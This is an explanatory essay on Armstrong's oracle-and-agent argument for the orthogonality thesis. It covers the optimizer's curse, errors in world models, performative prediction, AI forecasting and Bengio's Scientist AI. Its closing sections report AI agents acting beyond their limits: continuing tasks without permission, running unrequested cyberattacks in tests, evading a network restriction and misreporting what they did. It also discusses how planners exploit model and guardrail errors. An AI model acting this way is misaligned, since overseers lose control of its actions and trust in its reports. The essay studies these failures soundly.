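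Another reader of the draft argued that a superintelligence would come out of a long development process, paid for by people who wanted something from it, and so would not be a random sample from all possible minds. The reader called this an extremely narrow "socio-economic" filter and expected the resulting goals to cluster around making profits or serving human purposes. Someone else argued that an AI that learned from human culture would also pick up human ideas about which goals were stupid. On this view, we can learn about as little about real AI from the set of all possible minds as we can about a person's future children from the set of all arrangements of that person's molecules.

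These are good reasons to reject the idea that all goals are equally likely, but weaker reasons to feel reassured. Armstrong notes that developers may fail to instil the goals they choose, or may instil them exactly and discover that they wanted something else. He also asks why failed attempts should lead AIs towards a small set of goals when accidents could just as well produce a wider range than anyone intended. Even if developers succeed in building a profit maximiser, it may not be good for everybody else.

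One commenter suggested that agents with strange goals might be possible but unstable, so that any small change would start a drift towards the right goal. Mistakes would then correct themselves, and building a harmful AI would take deliberate effort. Armstrong's published answer is that an agent with goal G would try to prevent such a drift, for the same reason that the demon rejects a change of goal. This is convincing for an agent that can predict the effects of a change and resist it, but less so for a system early in training, which may be able to do neither.

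Armstrong told readers who wanted arguments about real AI projects that the paper was a "first step", aimed mainly at philosophers. In the published version, he accepts that a particular team will build the first AIs with particular methods, and that these will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. He says the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so they have to work carefully to instil the goals they want.

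This warning requires only that some harmful goals are compatible with high intelligence, not that every possible goal is, and that ordinary mistakes could produce one of those harmful goals. The impossible designer and the oracle give good reasons to accept that some harmful goals are compatible with high intelligence. To estimate how often mistakes will produce such a goal, designers have to study the training methods they use.

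## What happens when the predictor is imperfect and the agent searches hard

Armstrong's oracle always answers accurately, but any predictor that people build will make mistakes. Small mistakes often lead to only slightly worse advice. But an agent picks the plan that looks best, and a plan can look best either because it is good or because the predictor overrated it. The more plans the agent compares, the more the predictor's errors influence its choice.

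### The best of a thousand estimates

Suppose a chemist uses a predictor to estimate how much good each of n new molecules would do as a medicine. All of them are useless, so each has a true value of 0. The predictor's estimates are right on average, but each contains an independent error drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The molecule with the highest estimate is therefore the one with the largest error.

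Let Φ(x) be the probability that a single error, measured in units of σ, is below x. The largest of n errors is below x only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest error, so its average is

σ · ∫ x · n · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve itself and the integral runs over all x. Evaluating it numerically gives:

| Molecules compared | Average overrating of the best-looking one |
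|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

A million molecules would bring it to about 4.9σ. The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name and proved that it doesn't depend on the bell curve or on the options being equal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the proof, which needs only that the estimate of each option is right on average:

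1. The option that looks best has an estimate at least as high as that of the option that really is best.
2. Its true value is no higher than that of the option that really is best.
3. So it is overrated by at least as much as the option that really is best.
4. The option that really is best is not overrated on average, so the average overrating of the chosen option is zero or more.

The effect shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1 and errors of standard deviation 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time, and the predictor overrates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. The 2006 paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected a year later. Errors that all the estimates share matter less, because a predictor that overrates every molecule by exactly 10 still ranks them correctly.

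### When a longer list makes the result worse

So far the chemist is only disappointed, since every choice was worthless. But suppose the choices also include an old medicine with a well-established value of 20, and σ is 10 for the new molecules. With 10 new molecules, there is a 21% chance that at least one useless molecule looks better than the old medicine. With 100 the chance is 90%, and with 1,000 it is practically certain. When that happens, a chemist who trusts the estimates gives up a medicine worth 20 for one worth nothing. An agent advised by Laplace's demon would never make this mistake, because adding plans to a list of perfectly known values can't make the best one worse.

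Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior for how good such options usually are. If the true values of new molecules follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, Bayes' rule turns an estimate y into

m + b · (y − m), where b = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The chemist's best of 1,000 molecules has an estimate of about 32. If new molecules average 0 and τ is 5, then b is 0.2 and the corrected value is about 6, so the chemist keeps the old medicine. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the new molecules when all the errors are the same size, but it can change the ranking when the list mixes well-known options with speculative ones.

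If the prior and the error sizes are right, the corrected values are no longer too high on average, even for the option the agent picks. But the correction depends heavily on the prior. If the chemist had assumed a τ of 20, b would be 0.8 and the corrected value about 26, high enough to abandon the old medicine. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that recommends this Bayesian remedy, asked where the prior was supposed to come from.

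Ben-Haim asks the same question and suggests a method that doesn't use a prior. The agent sets a minimum acceptable value, then picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the largest multiple of its usual error while the true value still meets that minimum. If the chemist needs a value of at least 10, the new molecule's estimate can be too high by up to 2.2 times its usual error. The old medicine's estimate can be too high by up to ten times its usual error of 1. The chemist still has to know the usual errors and somehow choose the minimum.

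One can estimate the prior from past options when there are many of them. *SAGE* (2026), which uses an AI agent to search for better prompts (the instructions given to a language model), does this for its own results. Adding up the measured gains of the winning prompts gave an improvement of 29.4%, which the paper calls optimistically biased. The measurement noise was larger than the estimated spread of the true gains, so b was below one half. The best correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that choosing the best option and estimating how good the chosen one is can require different methods.

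One reader of the post hoped that a superintelligence would suffer less from the curse than people do. Another expected the problem to be just as serious, because the universe will always be more complex than any mind's model of it. Bayes' rule corrects for errors whose size the predictor knows, but the predictor may not know the size of a mistake in its own model.

### A slightly wrong equation

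*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) gives the demon two pupils. Both can compute as fast as they like. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations but has slightly inexact data. The Freshman Apprentice also has inexact data, and his equations are slightly wrong.

The demon sets them to predict the fish in a pond. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. The Freshman thinks that next week's value is

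4r(1 − r)

while the true value is

3.6r(1 − r) + 0.32r(1 − 2r² + r³)

The two curves are hard to tell apart on a graph. They differ most near r = 0.853, where the Freshman predicts 0.500 and the true value is 0.495. He reasons that an equation this accurate must give accurate forecasts.

To see what happens, let both equations start from exactly 0.3, so that neither has any error in its data:

| Week | Freshman's forecast | True value |
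|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

By week 10 the Freshman would tell a warden to ban fishing in a pond that is more than a third full.

The Senior Apprentice can handle inexact data by giving probabilities. She spreads her starting guess over many nearby values and runs each one forward, which gives the best forecast her data allow. Frigg and colleagues gave both apprentices the same 1,024 starting points and counted how many ended up in each of 32 equal ranges. The two forecasts agreed fairly well at weeks two and four, but at week eight they hardly overlapped, and the Freshman gave high probabilities to things that didn't happen. In 2,048 repetitions from random starting positions, his week-eight probabilities were close to hers only about a quarter of the time, and almost half the time they were about as far apart as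 in the first run.

Even his four-week forecasts lose him money. The Freshman opens a casino where customers bet on which range the pond will be in four weeks later, and he sets the payouts from his own probabilities. If he thinks a range has a 1 in 32 chance, a winning £1 bet pays £32. When the real chance is 1 in 8, he pays out £4 on average for every £1 staked. Nine customers start with £1,000 each and bet a tenth of their money every round. Each bets on ranges with a different level of probability, and none knows anything the casino doesn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them have at least ten times what they started with. In 2,048 further trials, most casinos with £1 million went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond round 40.

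Frigg and colleagues object to having the Freshman average over many possible equations, as a Bayesian would. They argue that nobody knows how to define the set of all possible models or spread probabilities over it, and that the true equation may not be among those anyone has thought of. They suggest a cruder defence, which is to set a minimum probability for every event. If the casino sets it at 0.2, no £1 bet can pay more than £5, and none of the nine customers gets rich. But the resulting numbers no longer add up like probabilities, so an adviser can't simply put them into the usual formula for expected value.

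### How common the problem is

Frigg and colleagues call this the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect, which comes from inexact data. They think it threatens detailed long-range climate projections. Several philosophers disagree. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Goodwin and Winsberg (2016) treat the pond as an argument by analogy and point out that it differs from many models that scientists use for prediction. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) accept that small changes to a model's structure sometimes ruin its forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, but they ask how often this happens.

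*Climate modelling and structural stability* explains that the general argument depends on whether the systems are *structurally stable*, meaning that a small change in the equation changes their histories only a little. Frigg and colleagues cite a theorem that some systems can't even be approximated by structurally stable ones. They admit they know of no rigorous proof that forecasts for such systems must drift apart, and they put the burden of proof on the people who use the models. In a later article, Frigg and Smith argue that the criticisms fail.

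The critics have the stronger argument about how far the pond example generalises, since one equation with one variable is little evidence about a climate model. The kind of question also matters. By weeks 16 and 32 the apprentices' forecasts looked alike again, because both had spread out towards the pond's long-run average pattern. Someone who wants to know how often the pond is nearly empty could therefore do quite well with the Freshman's equation, though Frigg and colleagues warn that this won't hold for every system. But for the theory of ideal advisers, one clear case is enough to show that an adviser can be nearly right about the laws without being nearly right about the future, or even about its probabilities.

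### Planning inside a learned model

Most builders of AI agents have no equations to start from, so they train a neural network, called a *world model*, on records of what happened after various actions. A planner tries many sequences of actions in the model and carries out the one that scores best.

One such model can serve several goals. In 2025 researchers at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a network trained on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a second part on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict how a movement would change the scene. Neither stage used rewards. To set a goal, a person gives the robot a photograph of the desired result. The planner samples many series of movements, predicts the scene each would produce, and selects those whose predicted scene is closest to the photograph. The robot makes the first movement and plans again.

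The researchers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an object and put it elsewhere, depending on the object. A new task required a new photograph but no retraining. This is good evidence that prediction and goal can be separate in a working machine. However, the tasks were short, and for the longer ones people supplied photographs of the intermediate steps.

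A planner can also find and use a world model's mistakes. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed this in 2018 with a version of the video game *Doom* in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict the next picture and whether the player would die. Then they evolved a small controller, keeping the versions that survived longest in the network's imitation of the game, and tested the winner in the real game.

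A setting called the temperature determined how random the network's predictions were:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller played almost perfectly in the model but scored slightly below random play's average of 210 in the real game. The model's monsters hardly ever fired, so the controller never had to learn to dodge. In some early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that made fireballs disappear as they formed. Raising the temperature made the model harder to exploit, but too much randomness made it less useful for training.

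The errors in the *Doom* model were systematic, whereas the chemist's were random. Measuring the winning molecule again would probably have exposed the chemist's error, but running the winning controller in the model a thousand more times would only have confirmed its high score. Ha and Schmidhuber found the fault by playing the real game. Vonich and Hakim's weather maps, which they had adjusted to suit GraphCast, may be another example.

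Engineers often train several networks on the same records and lower the scores of plans on which the networks disagree. This catches mistakes that differ between networks. But if no recorded game contains a certain trick, all the networks may be wrong about it in the same way.

### When the prediction changes the data

Retraining a model on what happens after people start using it should correct its mistakes. But if people react to the model's predictions, using it changes the data it will learn from next. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt analysed this in their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*, three years before the survey of the same name.

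Write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that the world produces while people use the model with those settings, and ℓ(z; θ) for the *loss*, the size of the model's error on a data point z. Retraining takes the data produced by the current settings and picks the settings that would have fitted them best:

θ(next) = arg min over θ of the average of ℓ(z; θ), for z from D(θ(now))

Settings that retraining leaves unchanged are *performatively stable*. Three numbers determine whether retraining is guaranteed to reach such a point:

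- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how strongly the world reacts. If the settings change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε units on average.
- β, the *smoothness*, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change.
- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the settings change. A large γ means that each set of data has one clearly best answer.

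Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this is below one, that is, if

ε < γ/β

there is exactly one stable point, and retraining approaches it from any start. For a model that predicts a single number and loses the square of its error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1.

Suppose a navigation app publishes the time it will take to cross a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when that time is high. If publishing θ minutes leads to a real crossing time of 50 − 1.5θ, then 20 minutes is stable, because publishing it leads to a real time of 20. But ε is 1.5, so an app that starts at 19 and then publishes each real time as its next prediction moves to 21.5, 17.75 and 23.4, getting further from 20 each time.

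A stable result need not be a good one. Suppose a bank charges more interest when its model predicts a higher risk of default, and the extra interest causes some of the defaults. A predicted risk of θ then produces a default rate of, say, 0.1 + 0.8θ. Here ε is 0.8, so retraining settles. If the bank first predicts that no one will default, 10% of its borrowers do. It retrains and raises its interest rates, and 18% default, then 24%, and so on until it predicts 50% and half its borrowers default.

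The average squared error in this example is

0.1 + 0.6θ − 0.6θ²

The bank's error is 0.10 at the start and 0.25, its maximum, at the stable point, so retraining has led the bank to the worst prediction available even by its own measure. Each round of retraining fits the current data without accounting for how the new prediction will change them. The *performatively optimal* settings have the smallest error on the data they themselves produce. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that the error on such data can form a hill instead of a valley, as it does here, even when the condition for retraining to settle holds. They also showed that the stable settings are close to the best ones in some cases, which is easiest to guarantee when people react only weakly to the predictions.

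The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and later work has relaxed it. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its settings, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the network's predictions rather than on its settings. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed the limit on how the world reacts by changing what counts as settling. They considered learning methods with *no regret*, which in the long run do almost as well on average as the best fixed settings would have done on the same data. If people pick one of the learner's past models at random each time, the resulting mixture is nearly stable, however abruptly the world reacts. The learner may first have to put a great many models into use, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*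 (2026) tries to reduce that number. But a stable mixture isn't necessarily any better for the bank or its borrowers.

### What small errors leave standing

If the predictor's value for *every* plan is within δ of the true value, the plan it rates highest is at most 2δ worse than the best plan, because it can overrate the chosen plan by at most δ and underrate the best one by at most δ. Under that condition, nearly perfect prediction gives nearly perfect advice, however many plans the agent compares.

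In the demon's table of paperclips and trees, the factory beats the divided land by 60 paperclips, so an agent that wants paperclips gets the right advice as long as every count is off by less than 30. For an agent that wants trees, the errors must be below 25. For one that wants matched pairs, the margin is 25 pairs, so the errors must be below 12.5. If counts can be off by 20, the advice about paperclips and trees is still right, but the predictor might recommend the factory to an agent that wants pairs.

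A real agent has too many possible plans for anyone to check every prediction, and builders normally measure a predictor's error as an average over recorded cases. This average can be low even when the errors for a few plans are enormous, and a thorough search tends to find those plans. The demon's agent gains from comparing every plan, but an agent with a merely good predictor may do better if it searches less or considers only plans similar to those already tried.

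Imperfect prediction does much less to weaken the claim that an agent's goal can be almost anything. Prediction errors make an agent less effective, but they give it no reason to prefer a kinder goal. The chemist with the useless molecule still wants to cure people, just as an agent that misjudges its factory goes on wanting paperclips.

With an imperfect predictor, the agent is no longer equally skilled at every goal. The demon's predictions are always right, but a learned model is usually most reliable for the kinds of action in the records it learned from. If those records come from foresters, the model may predict the growth of a wood to within a few trees but predict a factory's output poorly. An agent that wants paperclips can still use the model, but its plans will depend on the model's least reliable predictions.

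## How far present AI systems resemble the advisor and the obedient agent

Armstrong's pair depends on four assumptions: the adviser predicts accurately, its predictions don't depend on the goal, it only answers questions, and the agent follows its instructions. Real systems come much closer to some of these than to others, and have improved most visibly at prediction, which looked unpromising as recently as 2020.

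### A contest to predict children's lives

In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of a contest based on the Fragile Families study, which had followed several thousand American children since their birth around the year 2000. They gave 160 teams of researchers 12,942 pieces of information about 4,242 families, gathered up to the time the child was nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether a landlord had evicted them. The score was

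R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

Laplace's demon would score 1, and someone who always guessed the average would score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the squared error was 20% lower than it would be from guessing the average. Since √0.8 is about 0.89, the typical error was only 11% lower. A simple model with four inputs did almost as well as the best entries.

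A low score could mean that the data left out something important, that the methods were poor, or that much of a child's life depends on chance. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported interviews with 40 of the families and concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict, even with complex algorithms and large data sets. A model called life2vec, trained on richer records from Danish registers of work, income and health, beat earlier methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. But death is a different outcome from school grades, so we can't infer from this how a newer model would have done in the 2020 contest.

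### Language models against expert forecasters

Someone forecasting the news can keep looking for information until the deadline, unlike someone forecasting a life from old survey answers. The best news forecasters are called *superforecasters*. According to a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

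A general language model can attempt the same task with a page of instructions. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives its bots a news summary and a prompt to act as a professional forecaster at a job interview. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer before giving a probability. Start-ups add more research and combine several models. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia.

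The *Brier score*, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. When *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test with 1,000 questions, language models did significantly worse than the median superforecaster. A later post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.117 and a preview of Grok 4.20, which the institute ran in October 2025, at 0.102. A forecaster who always said 88.5% and was right 88.5% of the time would also score 0.102. Superforecasters were still ahead of the best models by 0.017, and the institute expected the models to catch up around November 2026.

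They may have done so sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The benchmark has two halves. One uses questions that a program generates from data series such as share prices, and AI systems had matched the superforecasters on those in May. The other takes its questions, which more often concern unusual events, from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median there too.

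The comparison is weakest on the human side. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with models' predictions on later questions. It admits that this adjustment gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment complains that the superforecasters "left the track two years ago". The complaint is fair, although Good Judgment's business is human forecasting, which gives it a stake in the answer.

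Another problem with the market questions, which Dominus (2026) describes in *The copier line*, is that forecasters receive the current market price and could do well by copying it. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough results had scored worse than the price. None had reliably beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A good score on these questions may therefore show only that a system can recognize when to keep the market's forecast.

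Metaculus makes a cleaner comparison, because its ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Older claims that AI beat superforecasters often relied on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* distrusts them because information about the answers can leak into the test. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals. Zero would be a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

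| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring figure comes from 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been the better one. The professionals beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. Individual professionals have kept an advantage for longer than the team has. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

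An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, ahead of hundreds of other entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winner. The cup is open to anyone and covers about four months, so it's weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals, and neither is much evidence about forecasts years ahead.

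AI systems have come closer to the demon's accuracy, at least on questions that resolve within months. They now forecast these about as well as the best people do. This is still far from the demon's certainty, but an agent can make good use of well-calibrated forecasts.

### Forecasts that depend on an action

Nearly all these questions are about what will happen. An adviser has to predict what would happen if somebody took a given action, and there is much less evidence on how well AI systems do this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which reports conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff thought the systems had improved since but were still behind top superforecasters.

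Even a good conditional forecast can be bad advice. If the economy is already failing, voters may throw out the government, and the economy may keep failing under the next one. The forecast "If the opposition wins, the economy will probably be weak" is then sound, but it is a poor reason to vote against the opposition, because the opposition's win would not have caused the weakness. The record of the captain who sailed south only in calm weather is misleading in the same way.

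The institute's staff suggested splitting such a forecast into many smaller ones, so that the only difference between two cases is the action itself. If z stands for everything that influences both the action and the outcome, the effect of an action a on an outcome y is

E(y | do(a)) = Σ P(z) · E(y | a, z)

where the sum runs over all the values of z. For the captain, z is the weather, and the formula gives the correct average of 70 crates for the southern route. Ten yes-or-no influences produce 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, far too many for a human panel but not for a program. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

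A language model may not have the complete list of influences that the formula needs, and omitting one important influence can make the answer wrong. The formula also needs forecasts for combinations that never occur in the records, which the model may not have either. For example, the captain has never sailed south in a storm, so no one can learn from her log that she would deliver nothing if she did.

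Testing an adviser is also hard, because we can observe only what followed from the action somebody took. The institute plans to use Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to see the range of results. They can then compare actions within the game as the demon could in the real world. Until such tests exist, a forecasting system's success on ordinary questions is little evidence of how well it would advise.

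### A world model that can be read off an agent's choices

The demon works out its predictions before it hears the goal. Something similar turns out to be true of agents that can pursue enough different goals, even if nobody built them with a separate predictor. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this under the following assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time.
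- The agent sees the complete state, has at least two possible actions, and never chooses at random.
- For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

A goal can have several steps, such as "reach the workshop, then fetch the hammer, then return". It can also include alternatives, such as "mend the machine or find an engineer", and the proof depends on these alternatives.

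Suppose a robot has a lever that works on some unknown share of pulls. We tell the robot to raise one arm and then pull the lever 100 times. If it raises its left arm, it succeeds if the lever works at most k times, and if it raises its right arm, it succeeds if the lever works more than k times. A robot that is good at meeting goals will choose the likelier option. If it raises its right arm for every k up to 69 and its left arm from 70 onwards, we can infer that the lever must work about 70% of the time, without inspecting the robot's internals or asking it for a probability.

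Now let P be the true probability that a given action in one state leads to another state, and P̂ the estimate that we get from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues proved that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.75 for an agent that can handle goals with only two steps, which makes the estimate worthless. The maximum error falls to about 0.075 with 101 steps and about 0.0075 with 10,001. An agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore have learned a great deal about how its world works.

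The agent may still have poor estimates of how likely rare events are. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, the limit on the error is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. The theorem is also not useful for agents that optimize only for the next moment. Richens and colleagues proved separately that such an agent can be perfect at its task while its choices give no information about the probabilities.

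Their experiment used a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the third assumption, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error. This is encouraging, although a 20-state world is very small. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and, when δ is below one half, to agents that choose partly at random.

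The theorem recovers a predictor from a capable agent, but Armstrong's argument goes in the other direction and builds an agent from a predictor. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to find good plans for any well-defined goal. But finding them can take an impossible amount of searching, as with the 100-switch lock.

The theorem also can't prove the orthogonality thesis, because it assumes an agent that is already good at a wide range of goals, so it doesn't cover the delivery robot that only ever visits the depot. It shows that an agent's choices contain information about the world, but not that the agent has a separate part that stores this information or uses it to plan.

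In the robot-arm system that Meta's researchers built, one part predicted and a separate part held the goal. A language model uses the same network to forecast an election and to carry out a task, so engineers can't simply remove one ability and keep the other. World models that are built separately are also less neutral than the demon's. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a world model needs to capture only the features that matter for its purpose, so a change of purpose may require a different model. Real systems resemble the demon and its agent in what a general agent must know, but their parts usually fit together differently.

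### Keeping the adviser and leaving out the agent

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build something like the demon without the obedient agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that current training methods could produce agents that deceive people or protect themselves against human wishes. It proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which is meant to explain the world without having goals of its own. One part of the system forms theories to explain data, and another uses the theories to answer questions. Both express uncertainty explicitly, so a question that the data can't settle should get a probability rather than a confident guess.

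In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. The paper is a proposal, and testing its safety claims requires a working system. Existing AI forecasters are less passive than the design requires. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that FutureSearch's system, when asked about the future of the common cold, started three helper programs and read 16 websites within two minutes. Laplace's demon already has its data, but a predictor inside the world has to collect them, and each search is a small action that may have side effects. A system that answers only from data people supply would avoid these searches but would know less.

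Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm, and a simple program would block the action if the estimate was too high. The agent should not get unlimited attempts. If the predictor wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 100 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Optimization can also lead an agent to exploit the guardrail's errors, just as it leads planners to exploit a model's errors.

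A guardrail only blocks actions, but a predictor needs little added to become half of an agent. As in Armstrong's oracle argument, another program only has to query it about possible actions and carry out the one that best serves a goal. The predictor needn't change, or even be able to detect the program. A simple version of this arrangement is already in use on prediction markets. On Kalshi, an American market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens. If the contract costs 40 cents and the forecaster gives the event a 55% chance, buying it has an expected profit of 15 cents before fees. A trading program compares the price with the forecast and places an order. Its goal is money, but if the event were a flood, a relief agency could use the same forecast to decide where to send blankets.

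FutureSearch bets on questions where its AI disagrees with the market, and it made 6% on an initial $100,000 between June and September 2026. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but luck may account for part of it because the result was selected from an enormous number of traders. Mantic's co-founder told The Straits Times that some customers already use the company's forecasts in trading decisions (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*).

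An adviser that only answers questions is feasible in a limited form, but whether it remains only an adviser depends on its users. Scientist AI might remove the danger that the predictor has aims of its own, but people could still use it to pursue harmful ones.

### An agent that goes beyond its instructions

The trading program obeys perfectly because it can do only one thing. Armstrong's agent could be equally simple, since the demon does all the thinking. Developers of AI agents, however, want a system that can take a loosely worded task and work out the steps itself. Such a system has to decide what its instructions permit, and it can get this wrong or act against its own conclusion.

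On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, it sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, which is a failure as an adviser as well as an agent.

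According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model had become less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before a task was complete, which was an improvement OpenAI wanted. Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model.

A toy calculation shows how training could produce this conflict, though it may not be what happened at OpenAI. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for finishing a task. It finishes 60% of the time if it stays within its limits and 90% of the time if it breaks them. Monitors catch one violation in ten and deduct c points. On average, breaking the limits gains the agent 0.3 points and loses it 0.1c, so training favours breaking them if c is below 3. But if the monitors sometimes penalise permitted actions by mistake, a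 very large penalty creates the opposite fault, because the agent can score higher by stopping early.

The UK's AI Security Institute had found a related problem in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In 29.2% of runs of simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model completed a software supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the model sometimes attacked targets after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds. In some cases its reasoning identified an action as outside the limits, but the model went ahead because the action seemed harmless or because no rule explicitly forbade it.

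These figures don't measure how often the public version would do such things. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. In a separate incident on 20 September, outside any simulation, an agent in training at OpenAI that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

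Armstrong's agent obeys by definition, so a better adviser can only make it better at its goal. With a trained agent, people have to measure how often it obeys, and it can become less obedient as it becomes more capable. If it doesn't reliably follow instructions, better predictions may only make it more effective at doing something else.
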